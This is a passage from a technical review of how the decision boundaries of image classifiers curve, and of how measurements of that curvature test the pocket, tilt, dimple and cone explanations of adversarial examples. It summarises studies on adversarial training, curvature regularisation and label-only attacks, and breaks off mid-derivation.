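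The two approaches agree. If we turn the axes so that the height runs along the gradient, the height function has zero slope at z, and its curvatures reduce to the projected Hessian divided by the gradient's length. For other axes, Paiton and colleagues' printed formula appears to have a wrong index, because its matrix of second derivatives isn't symmetric. This error vanishes on a sphere, so their test on one can't show whether the code has it too. It also vanishes if the code first turns the height axis to the gradient, and they recommend a change of axes for numerical stability. Their measurements may well be sound, but the standard formula didn't need correcting. They acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed the right curvatures for their own purposes.

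### Curvature of the loss

Many papers measure the Hessian of the loss at the image instead of the Hessian of F at the boundary. With two classes, the usual loss is ℓ = log(1 + e^(−F)). If p is the probability that the network gives the correct class, then

$$\nabla^2 \ell = p(1-p)\,\nabla F\,\nabla F^{\top} - (1-p)\,H$$

The second term contains the bending of F. The first is present even when F is linear and the boundary perfectly flat.

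Multiplying a linear classifier's scores by a positive constant changes the loss Hessian but leaves the decision boundary the same flat plane. For a classifier with a gradient of length 1 and an image 0.5 from the boundary, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 0.24. It rises to 0.66 when the scores are multiplied by 10, but falls to about 0.0003 when they are multiplied by 30, because the classifier then assigns almost all the probability to one class.

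Loss curvature therefore depends on how F bends, how steep F is, and how confident the network is. When training changes the loss curvature, the boundary's shape may or may not have changed.

### Networks without useful second derivatives

Most image classifiers use ReLUs, so their scores are piecewise linear. The Hessian of F is zero inside every linear region and undefined on the creases between regions, so curvature calculated directly from it would be zero at almost every boundary point of every ReLU network. Similarly, each side of a thousand-sided polygon is straight, although the whole shape is nearly a circle.

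One solution is to compare gradients a finite distance apart. For a unit vector z and a step h,

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

If the step h crosses many regions, this measures how much the gradient turns over the whole distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, see this as an advantage because they care about the neighbourhood of an image rather than an infinitely small patch. The disadvantage is that wiggles much smaller than h average out, so the boundary can still be rough at a finer scale when the measured value is low.

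The alternative is to replace the ReLUs. Paiton and colleagues trained networks with ELUs, which follow a smooth exponential curve for negative inputs and have a second derivative everywhere except at zero. The swap had little effect on accuracy, with or without an attack. It allows an exact calculation of curvature, but for a different network from the ones people usually train. They leave ReLU networks to future work.

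### Flat in most directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured all the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two small CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, LeNet and NiN (*Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, 2018). They measured them at the boundary point nearest each of 1,000 test images and averaged the sorted curvatures. Most were close to zero, but a few directions had clear positive or negative curvature. This explains why boundaries look flat in random subspaces, which seldom align with the few curved directions.

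The directions in which the boundary curves most are partly the same for every image. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions at 100 training images, extracted the 200 that the images had most in common, and tested them on images they hadn't used. The boundary near these new images curved much more along the leading shared directions than along random ones. The strongest shared directions look like small, localised stripes.

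Adversarial changes lie disproportionately in the space spanned by these 200 directions. For vectors scaled to length 1, the component in this space had length 0.64 for adversarial changes on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN, compared with 0.25 for a random vector and only about 0.1 for the difference between two randomly chosen images. This 6.5% of the dimensions therefore held about 40% of the adversarial changes' squared length. LeNet also made many more mistakes with noise added within this space than with equally strong noise perpendicular to it.

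The curvatures tended to be negative, so boundaries bulged towards images more than they curved around them. Fawzi and colleagues found the same tendency on ImageNet. Choosing the boundary point nearest the image could cause some of it, because positive curvature there can't exceed 1/d, where d is the distance to the image, while negative curvature has no limit. But d is about 0.1, so the limit is around 10, which leaves plenty of room for boundaries to curve around an image.

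*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of this work, used the sign of the boundary's mean curvature to detect adversarial examples. The mean curvature is usually negative when calculated from an ordinary image. An adversarial example sits just across the boundary, and from that side the same surface curves the opposite way, so the mean becomes positive. The method needs no retraining, but it works only for small changes that end close to the boundary.

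A few shared directions with positive curvature are also enough to make a classifier vulnerable to universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single change that alters the labels of most images when added to each of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved in 2017 that small universal perturbations exist if the boundaries near most images curve around them along a shared set of directions. If this set has m dimensions and a curvature of at least κ, with lengths measured in units of the distance to the boundary, a random vector from it needs a length of about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, up to a factor that depends on how many images' labels it must change.

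For m = 200 and κ = 0.01, the full formula implies that a perturbation of length 27 is enough to fool 90% of images. Random noise on CIFAR-10 would typically need a length of about 55, so even slight curvature helps an attacker who knows the shared directions. The mean curvature can still be negative, because the theorem requires positive curvature in only a small part of the space.

### Fine-tuning on adversarial examples

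None of those results came from comparing kinds of training. The best-known comparison is in the 2018 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They took ResNet-18 networks that had already had standard training and trained them further on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Starting from the same network helps separate the effect of the adversarial examples from other differences between training runs.

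The boundary itself was examined only in pictures. Each picture shows a plane through an image, with one axis pointing towards the boundary and the other chosen at random. After fine-tuning, the boundary was further from the image and visibly straighter. However, a random axis would usually miss the few directions in which the boundary curves strongly.

Their numerical results are for the loss. They used finite differences to compute all 3,072 eigenvalues of the loss Hessian at 100 random test images, and found that the large ones became much smaller on both data sets after fine-tuning. The effect also showed in how well different attacks worked. With a limit of 4 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, it kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. One linear step had become nearly as effective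 as twenty steps, as we would expect if the loss is close to linear within that range.

A further measurement suggests that F itself became more nearly linear, so the change isn't only a matter of confidence. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and the most curved direction of the loss rose from 0.43 to 0.90. If F were exactly linear, only the first term of the two-class formula would contribute curvature, and the cosine would be 1 because that term points along the gradient. These networks have ten classes, however, for which the formula is more complicated.

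### How curvature affects the distance

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then asked whether low curvature should make a network more robust. They assumed that the loss near the image is quadratic, and that the label changes when the loss reaches a threshold. Let c be the gap between the current loss and that threshold, g the gradient of the loss, ν ≥ 0 the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian and u the matching eigenvector. The distance d then satisfies

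$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right) \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{|g\cdot u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{(g\cdot u)^2}}-1\right)$$

A change of length a can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖a + ½νa², so the lower bound is the length at which this expression equals c. For the upper bound, we move only along u and find the length at which the loss reaches the threshold.

With ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and g·u = 0.5, the lower and upper bounds are 1 and 2 when the curvature ν is 0. They fall to 0.62 and 0.78 at ν = 2, and to 0.36 and 0.40 at ν = 10, because an upward curve reaches the threshold sooner than a straight line with the same starting slope.

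A linear function with a steep gradient is easy to attack, but adding upward curvature while keeping the gradient and starting loss fixed makes the attack even easier. This helps to resolve the apparent contradiction between curvature's role in vulnerability and the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear.

The theorem holds the gradient and the gap fixed, whereas training changes both along with the curvature. It also concerns the curvature of the loss rather than that of the boundary. The boundary's curvature affects how far away the boundary is in directions other than the nearest one, and so how many ways there are to reach it with a change only slightly longer than d. It can't alter the nearest distance, which is d by definition.

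### Training directly for low curvature

If low curvature is what makes adversarially trained networks robust, then lowering it by other means should also work. The 2018 paper tests this with a method called curvature regularisation, or CURE. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of the loss Hessian equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over Gaussian vectors z. Estimating that average takes many directions, so CURE uses one direction that tends to be strongly curved:

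1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the image, take the sign of each entry, and scale the result to length 1. This is the FGSM direction, z.
2. Compute the gradient again at x + hz.
3. Add the squared length of the difference between the two gradients to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a weight, and update the network.

The penalty trains the network to keep its gradient steady along the FGSM direction, without training it on the labels of altered images. It requires two backward passes per image, compared with about ten for a strong attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it for 20 epochs to networks that had already undergone standard training.

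Their CIFAR-10 results under 20 steps of PGD, with a limit of 8 brightness levels, were as follows:

| Network and test images | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE recovered most of the benefit of adversarial training. The loss curvature fell steadily over the 20 epochs while the robust accuracy rose, and the eigenvalues ended close to those of the adversarially fine-tuned network.

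A penalty on gradient differences could in principle make the attack fail by giving it useless gradients. One check for this, running PGD for 100 steps, lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Another, an attack that uses no gradients, left accuracy at 44.5%. These checks were reasonable for 2018, but they predate AutoAttack, and a stronger attack might find more errors.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature causes the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because shrinking the loss gradients everywhere would also reduce the CURE penalty. Their theorem links smaller gradients to larger distances, so part of the gain in robustness could come from smaller gradients. CURE fell short of adversarial training by 4 to 7 percentage points, which they attributed either to effects beyond second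 order or to poorly tuned settings.

A related approach controls the error of the linear approximation over the whole cube around an image, where CURE checks a single direction. Let

$$\gamma(\varepsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\,\big|$$

The loss anywhere in the cube is then at most ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ(ε). A network that keeps all three terms small has no adversarial examples within the limit. *Adversarial robustness through local linearization* (Qin et al., 2019) used this idea for training. Finding γ(ε) takes an inner search, as in adversarial training, but for the point where the loss is least linear rather than where it is highest. If the search misses a narrow peak, its estimate of γ(ε) is too small, and the loss can exceed the computed bound.

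### Direct measurements after adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues compared the curvature of the decision boundary itself in two ResNet-50 networks with ELUs, one with standard and one with adversarial training. They used 50 CIFAR-10 test images, five from each class. For each image, they computed the principal curvatures at the boundary points along the first ten orthogonal directions that their search had found.

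Adversarial training made the boundary flatter at these points. It also flattened the boundary between pairs of ordinary test images, though to a lesser extent. That boundary is usually much further from either image. At every point measured, both networks' boundaries had some positive and some negative principal curvatures. The standard network's mean curvature tended to be more negative, so its boundary bulged towards the images, in line with the findings of Fawzi and colleagues on much smaller networks.

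When restricted to the subspace spanned by the close directions, the curvature was much stronger than in random subspaces of the same image space. The difference between the two kinds of training was also larger there. Comparing the two networks only in random directions would have shown a small difference, which might have suggested that adversarial training hardly changes the boundary's shape.

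Repeating the analysis with the larger WideResNet-70-16 gave similar curvature profiles, though it covered only ten images and eight directions because the calculation takes a lot of computation. On MNIST the curvatures were smaller overall, but the adversarially trained network's boundary curved more within the close directions than the CIFAR-10 network's did. Paiton and colleagues show nearly all of these results in plots without listing the values, so the amount of flattening is hard to state exactly.

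These curvatures describe the boundary only at points that a gradient-based search found, not at any that it missed. Near-zero curvature in most directions rules out needle tips at those points, because a needle tip bends sharply in every tangent direction. A thin wedge would be harder to notice because it bends sharply in only one direction.

### Flattening and scale

Curvature has units of one over length, so if adversarial training enlarged the boundary around an image sevenfold without changing its shape, every principal curvature would be seven times smaller. In these experiments the median distance grew by a factor of seven to nine, so we should expect a large fall in curvature even if the shape stayed the same. Multiplying the curvature by the distance would remove this effect, but Paiton and colleagues don't report that product.

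The ratio of their distances allows a rough comparison of flatness that doesn't depend on scale. The median distance along the tenth orthogonal direction was about 1.5 times the distance along the first with standard training, and about 1.8 times with adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore made the boundary somewhat flatter relative to its distance from the image, but the ratio was still well short of the 3.2 that a single flat boundary would give.

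The number of steps DeepFool takes is also independent of scale, because scaling up all distances lengthens each step by the same factor. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword*, ran DeepFool on two ResNet-50 networks and 1,000 ImageNet images. The median number of steps was 4 with standard training and 2 with adversarial training, and the maximum fell from 15 to 4. DeepFool treats the score differences as linear at each step, so fewer steps mean the differences are closer to linear on the way to the boundary. For one image, the researchers also traced the score difference along DeepFool's path. In the adversarially trained network, the path stayed much closer to the straight line from the image to the path's end point.

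This is the clearest evidence that adversarial training changes the shape of the scores as well as their scale. But it concerns only the scores between the image and the boundary. Even if they are nearly linear there, the boundary itself may still curve to either side.

### Attackers who see only the label

A flatter boundary can also help an attacker. Rahmati and colleagues studied attacks in which the attacker sees only the network's top label for each submitted image, not its scores or gradients. In the most effective attacks of this kind, the attacker starts from a point on the boundary, submits slightly altered copies of it, and uses the side each copy falls on to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker then uses that direction to find a boundary point closer to the original image, and repeats the process.

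If the boundary is flat, the perpendicular direction is the same everywhere on it, so an estimate of that direction made at one point is still right at another. On a curved boundary the estimate is valid only nearby, so the attacker has to submit more images.

Rahmati and colleagues defined the robustness gain as the length of the change needed to fool the adversarially trained network, divided by the length needed for the standard one. With DeepFool, an attack that has full access to the network, the average length was 3.618 for the adversarially trained network and 0.209 for the standard one, a gain of about 17. The gain was lower for three attacks that use only the network's output labels, tested on 300 images, but it grew as these attacks made more queries to the network.

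The gain could also be low for a reason other than flatness. An attack of this kind starts from a misclassified image that may be equally far from the original image for both networks, so the gain starts near 1 whatever the curvature. After only a few queries, the attack is still far from the standard network's nearest boundary point, which alone keeps the gain low.

A comparison between two of the attacks is more convincing. GeoDA explicitly assumes that the boundary has low curvature, while HopSkipJump relies less on this assumption. With the same number of queries, the two attacks produced changes of about the same length against the standard network, but GeoDA's were much shorter than HopSkipJump's against the adversarially trained network. This suggests that the adversarially trained network has a flatter boundary, but the attacks also differ in other ways, so it is not a controlled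 test. All three attacks still needed larger changes to fool the adversarially trained network than the standard one, though by a smaller factor than the DeepFool figure suggests.

### Noise in the gradients

Differentially private training adds noise to the weight updates, rather than to the images as noise training does, to hide whether any particular image was in the training data. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss for each image separately, shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to C before updating the weights.

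Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, compared differentially private training with standard training on MNIST. Private training reduced the mean distance to the boundary from 1.965 to 1.654 in ℓ2 and from 0.154 to 0.131 in ℓ∞. Under 40 steps of PGD with a limit of 0.1 per pixel, accuracy was 80.4% after standard training and 60.9% after private training. The largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, averaged over 100 test images, was about 100 times higher in the private network.

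The distances come from applying the linear formula once at each image. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary had found that this approximation can be very inaccurate, so the 16% drop in ℓ2 distance is a rough estimate, but the PGD results also suggest a decrease.

The hundredfold rise in curvature is weaker evidence that the boundary bends more, because loss curvature also depends on the network's confidence. In the linear example above, changing confidence alone altered the loss curvature by a factor of more than 2,000. The private network was less accurate on unaltered images (96.5% compared with 99.1%), and noisy updates may well have left it less confident too. Tursynbek and colleagues also show a slice in which the private network's boundary looks more curved, but it is a single slice with a random axis.

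On CIFAR-10, private training reduced both distances by about 11%. The reported averages fell from 0.268 to 0.238 for ℓ∞ and from 0.178 to 0.158 for ℓ2, but these labels are probably swapped, because the ℓ∞ distance can't be larger than the ℓ2 distance. Private training didn't always make a network more fragile. On MNIST, setting C very high, which also increases the noise, improved resistance to strong FGSM attacks.

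Randomness during training is therefore not enough to move the boundary away from images or to flatten it, and the effect depends on what the noise is added to. None of these curvature studies measured a network trained on noisy images, so the main evidence that such networks have flatter boundaries is still the isoperimetric saturation that Georgiev and colleagues reported.

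## Spikes, pockets and cones as explanations of adversarial examples

A classifier can label an image correctly under heavy random noise even when a misclassified point lies very close to that image. Researchers have proposed several shapes for the error set to explain this, but often conflate them. The errors might form scattered pockets, thin regions or cones. The boundary might instead be flat but tilted close to the images, or it might follow the images closely and dip around each one. These shapes differ in how noise affects classification and in the direction and distance of the nearest error, so measurements can help to tell them apart.

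### Isolated pockets

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. They suggested the pockets might be dense, like the rational numbers. Every stretch of the number line contains rational numbers, but a number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the analogy between adversarial examples and rational numbers with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers. The classifier labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. It makes no errors on random test numbers, yet misclassified numbers lie arbitrarily close to each of them.

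Random noise would never land on errors like these, but they would lie in every direction and the distance to the nearest would be zero. A neural network can't behave exactly like this because its scores are continuous. If the correct class has the highest score at an image, it also does throughout some small ball around that image. At most, the errors could be small pockets scattered at some distance from the image.

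Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such pockets. Adversarial examples also transfer between networks, which is hard to explain if each network has its own accidental pockets. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for a linear MNIST classifier, with an average change of 0.1 per pixel. A network with two hidden layers misclassified 35.9% of them, but it made no errors on images with Gaussian noise of the same size. Many adversarial examples even transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

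### Thin regions that noise misses

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, proposed that low-density error regions surround natural images. Random noise seldom lands in these regions, but an attack that follows the gradient finds them within a few steps. The researchers used both properties to detect adversarial images:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and measure how much the class probabilities change. Reject the image if they change a lot.
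2. Run PGD on the image and count the steps until the label changes. Reject the image if this takes many steps.

An adversarial image just across the boundary fails the first test, because noise easily moves it back. An attacker can push the image deeper into the wrong class so that it resists noise, but then PGD needs more steps to move it out of that class, so it fails the second test.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-101. The attacker knew how the detector worked and could change each pixel by up to 0.1, a change that is often visible. With thresholds that wrongly rejected 20% of ordinary images, the detector caught at least 49% of adversarial images under every attack setting they tried. An earlier detector caught at most 0.3%.

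Attacks that evaded one test more often were caught more often by the other. When PGD-based attacks used a small learning rate, the noise test caught 58.5% of the images and counting steps towards a chosen class caught 20.5%. With a learning rate ten times larger, the noise test caught 6.6% and counting steps caught 72.4%. However, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated this detector with an attack designed for it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

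The two properties also hold better on some data sets than on others. The network tolerated noise only up to σ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.1 on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues also expected CIFAR-10 images to be further from the boundary. They advised against using the detector where its assumptions fail.

The main objection to thin regions as an explanation is that a nearby flat boundary would produce the same results, because noise rarely crosses it but a gradient step goes straight to it. Thin regions would be distinguishable only if the error rate under noise were well below the rate predicted for a half-space at the measured distance.

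How far the error rate under noise falls below the flat-boundary prediction depends on how many directions the error region is thin in. Suppose the region starts 0.2 from the image and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1. If the region is everything beyond a flat boundary, 2.3% of noisy copies land in it. If it is a flat sheet only 0.01 thick, 0.5% still do, and the half-space formula, which estimates distance from this share by assuming a flat boundary, gives 0.26, close to the true 0.2. But if the region is a needle that extends outwards without limit and is only 0.1 wide in 20 of its sideways directions, the share drops to about one in ten billion and the formula gives 0.64. The gap between the estimated and true distances is therefore much larger for a needle than for a sheet, which makes the needle easier to detect.

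Ford and colleagues found that for most images, the distance to the nearest error was close to the half-space prediction, which is evidence against needle-shaped error regions as the usual cause of adversarial examples. Some images may still have them, since the panda photograph they tested had an error at a tenth of the predicted distance.

### A flat boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin argued that adversarial examples can arise without an unusually shaped boundary. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction of low variance and come very close to the images while still separating the classes.

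Let c be the unit vector perpendicular to a flat boundary, and let z be a direction in which the data barely vary. Write

$$c = \cos(\theta)\,a + \sin(\theta)\,z$$

where a is a direction that separates the classes. If the data don't vary along z at all and the boundary pivots in line with them, tilting it multiplies every image's distance by the same factor and changes no labels. An image that was a distance D from the untilted boundary is now D cos θ away. As θ approaches 90 degrees, the distance approaches zero.

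This only requires that the data vary very little along z. In one of their examples, the data follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 along a and one millionth along z. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of points but makes the typical distance to the boundary about six times smaller.

Tanay and Griffin tested this with linear support vector machines, which look for a flat boundary with a wide margin, trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. They measured the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. The angle was about 4 degrees with strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and about 83 degrees with very weak regularisation. With very weak regularisation, the classifier also began to overfit, and the changes needed to fool it became smaller and looked like random noise. Test error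 was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

In an extreme case, the data were first rescaled so that directions with almost no variance counted as much as the others. The classifier's test error was still only 1.5%, but changing an input by about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change its predicted label.

They also used this task to question whether high dimension alone creates adversarial examples. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of dimensions by more than 50. The ℓ2 change needed to fool the classifier on 99% of test images rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the image's width. The change per pixel therefore stayed about the same.

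If tilting explains adversarial examples, the boundary is flat, so the distance predicted from noise should match the measured distance. The nearest error should also lie in a direction of low variance and belong to a large region rather than a thin one. The agreement Ford and colleagues found between predicted and measured distances fits this explanation well.

A tilted boundary explains the results on direction less well. Natural images vary most at low spatial frequencies, so a tilted boundary should be closest along high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the boundary was closest along low frequencies on MNIST and ImageNet. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary was close in dozens of orthogonal directions on CIFAR-10, which isn't possible for a single flat boundary.

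Tanay and Griffin proved their results only for linear classifiers and hypothesized that they extend to deep networks. They suspected that overfitting causes adversarial examples in deep networks. But adversarial examples can transfer between networks with separate training sets, which suggests that overfitting to particular images isn't the whole cause.

### Dimples around the images

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that the decision boundary is curved and lies close to the data. They assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. In their account, training first brings the boundary close to this surface, which they call clinging. It then creates shallow dimples by pushing the boundary slightly to one side or the other around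 each group of training images.

Natural images can be pictured as lying on a sheet of paper, with the decision boundary as a second sheet almost touching it. The boundary passes just below the cats and just above the dogs. Moving along the paper turns a cat image into another cat-like image, but moving it a short way down, across the boundary, is enough to change its label. The resulting image is off the paper, so it needn't look like a dog.

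In a 2019 experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images to fool one network, labelled each image with the wrong class that network predicted, and trained a new network on these images alone. The new network nevertheless labelled many ordinary test images correctly. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this happens because the altered images form a shifted copy of the surface on which the original images lie, and a boundary fitted to this copy with the wrong labels ends up close to the original boundary.

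If the dimpled model is right, the direction to the nearest error should be almost perpendicular to the image surface, and errors along the surface should be much further away. Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into fewer numbers and rebuild it. They used 16 dimensions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They then restricted PGD either to directions along the surface or to directions perpendicular to it.

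Attacks along the surface needed changes four to six times as long as unrestricted attacks, while attacks perpendicular to it needed changes only slightly longer. But we would expect a similar result from a flat boundary with no relation to the surface, because the surface has so few dimensions. The √(n/m) rule for random subspaces gives the expected values in this table, where an unrestricted attack has length 1:

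| Data set | Along surface, measured | Along surface, expected | Perpendicular, measured | Perpendicular, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.6 | 7.0 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet | 5.7 | 6.5 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Only CIFAR-10 shows the extra preference for perpendicular directions that the dimpled model requires. A direct measurement of the angles also found that adversarial changes on CIFAR-10 were slightly more perpendicular to the surface than random vectors would be, while those on MNIST and ImageNet were less perpendicular. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST may be an exception because a linear classifier can separate its digits.

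The autoencoders may also be too inaccurate for this test. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its rebuilt version was 7.88 by one reported figure and about 0.55 by another, while the boundary was only about 0.3 away. The directions of the surface at the rebuilt version may therefore be quite different from those at the image itself.

Evidence for the clinging phase is also mixed. Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and saw the average distance to the boundary fall during the first few epochs and then fluctuate. Mickisch and colleagues saw it jump in the first epoch and then decline, even late in training. Both groups found that the boundary was already close to the images before training, so there may be little need for a phase that brings it there.

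The model also predicts that adversarial training will deepen the dimples if it moves images further off the surface and keeps their labels. Shamir and colleagues expect noise training to deepen them too, because most directions of random noise also leave the surface. Deeper dimples would explain why both kinds of training increase the distance to the boundary.

But the boundary would then have to turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary bent less after adversarial training, even at boundary points between pairs of test images. This counts against the prediction, although the sharpest turns may lie at points they did not measure.

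### Cones and persistence

A cone-shaped error region has its tip near the image and widens with distance from it. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds Are Odd*, observed that adversarial examples often lie inside such cones, and that the classifier predicts the original class outside them.

In high dimensions, even a wide cone is extremely hard to hit with noise. Suppose the sides of a round cone are at 45 degrees to its axis. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image 5.5 sideways, so to land inside the cone the image would also have to move at least 5.5, or 55 standard deviations, along the axis. An adversarial example a short way inside the tip should also be very unstable, because even faint noise moves it out through the sides.

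Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measured this kind of instability. They call a point x (γ, σ)-stable if the classifier C gives at least a share γ of its noisy copies the same label as x:

$$\Pr\big[C(x+\delta) = C(x)\big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The test adds random noise to copies of an image and counts the labels the classifier assigns to them. It doesn't use the correct label, so it works for both ordinary and adversarial images.

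The γ-persistence of a point is the largest noise level σ* for which the point is stable at every lower level. In most experiments γ was 0.7, so persistence is roughly how much noise a point can take before 30% of its copies change label. The search works as follows:

1. Start with noise levels of 0.5 and 1.5. Halve the lower one until the point is stable, and double the upper one until it isn't.
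2. Test the level halfway between them.
3. If the point is stable there, make this the new lower level. Otherwise, make it the new upper level.
4. Repeat until the share of unchanged labels is close enough to γ.

Bell and colleagues applied this to MNIST networks of different sizes, using 300 ordinary and 300 adversarial images for each. On ImageNet, they attacked pictures of goldfinches with six methods, aiming for 28 randomly chosen classes. Some of their average results were:

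| Network and data set | Adversarial change per pixel | Persistence, ordinary images | Persistence, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, strong regularisation, MNIST | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units, MNIST | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.793 | 0.093 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.0194 | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.0154 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

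Adversarial images were less persistent than ordinary ones in the larger networks, by a factor of about 13 for VGG16, but more persistent in the one-layer network.

The absolute values for ImageNet look doubtful. If both columns use the same units, random noise about as large as an adversarial change would alter 30% of VGG16's labels. This conflicts with the results of Yu and colleagues, whose ResNet-101 tolerated noise of σ = 0.1. A scaling error shared by all the persistence values wouldn't affect their ratios.

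Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along a straight line from a picture of a goldfinch to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled "indigo bunting". Persistence changed mainly at the decision boundary, where it dropped sharply. They took this drop, together with the low persistence of adversarial images, as strong evidence that adversarial examples lie inside cones or other highly curved regions.

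Some of their observations do not fit a cone surrounded by the original class. If an adversarial image lay in such a cone, adding noise should return it to the original class, but often a third label became the most common instead. For two other adversarial goldfinches, the original label was not the most common at any noise level.

### Whether low persistence implies a cone

A point just beyond a flat boundary also has low persistence. If it is a distance δ inside its region, the half-space formula gives

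$$\sigma^* = \frac{\delta}{\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)} \approx 1.9\,\delta \quad \text{for } \gamma = 0.7$$

Persistence therefore approaches zero as the point approaches the boundary, even without a cone. Attacks that search for small changes tend to stop just across the boundary, so we should expect the adversarial examples they find to have low persistence.

Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, defines the change per pixel as the ℓ2 length of the change divided by √n, so the average length for the convolutional network with 512 channels on MNIST was about 2.8. If the boundary were flat, a persistence of 0.093 would put the adversarial image 0.049 beyond it, so an attack that overshot the boundary by less than 2% of its length would be enough to produce this result.

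In the one-layer network, by contrast, the boundaries are essentially flat, so a persistence of 12.22 means that the adversarial images were on average at least 6.4 beyond the boundary, out of a total change of about 7.8. The attack evidently went much further past the boundary than it needed to. Differences in persistence between networks therefore partly reflect how far the attack overshot.

The sharp drop in persistence along the line to the adversarial image is better evidence. If the boundary were flat, persistence would fall steadily as the line approached it and rise at the same rate on the other side. If persistence is instead high just before the crossing and low just after, the original class must occupy most of the surrounding space at the noise level that the search found.

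By definition, persistence should still be close to zero on both sides of any smooth boundary, because every smooth surface looks flat at a small enough scale. But the search doesn't test every lower noise level, so it can miss this dip and return a higher value.

The drop implies that the boundary curves, but it needn't curve much. If the error set for a CIFAR-10 image were a ball with a radius of 290, a small patch of its surface would look almost flat. From a point on the surface, noise with σ = 0.1 moves the image about 5.5 sideways, and over that distance the surface curves away by 0.05, or half a standard deviation. About 70% of noisy copies then land outside the ball. A slight bulge in thousands of directions can therefore have the same effect as a sharp tip. This explanation agrees with the negative mean curvature that Fawzi and colleagues measured, and it doesn't require cones.

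Dividing an adversarial image's persistence by its distance from the boundary would give a more specific test. The ratio is 1.9 for a flat boundary and about √2/√n, or 0.05 on MNIST, for a point on the axis of a round cone with sides at 45 degrees. Bell and colleagues didn't report these distances. They also didn't compare persistence between standard and adversarial training, so their results can't show whether adversarial training removes cones.

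### How training can create narrow error regions

Although the evidence for cones is weak, adversarial training with FGSM can clearly create narrow error regions. FGSM takes a single step of the full size ε, so the network is trained on the end point of the step but on none of the points between it and the original image.

Let F be the correct class's score minus its strongest rival's, and let s be the fraction of the step taken, from 0 at the image to 1 at the end. Suppose that along the step

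$$F(s) = 1 - 5s + 5s^2$$

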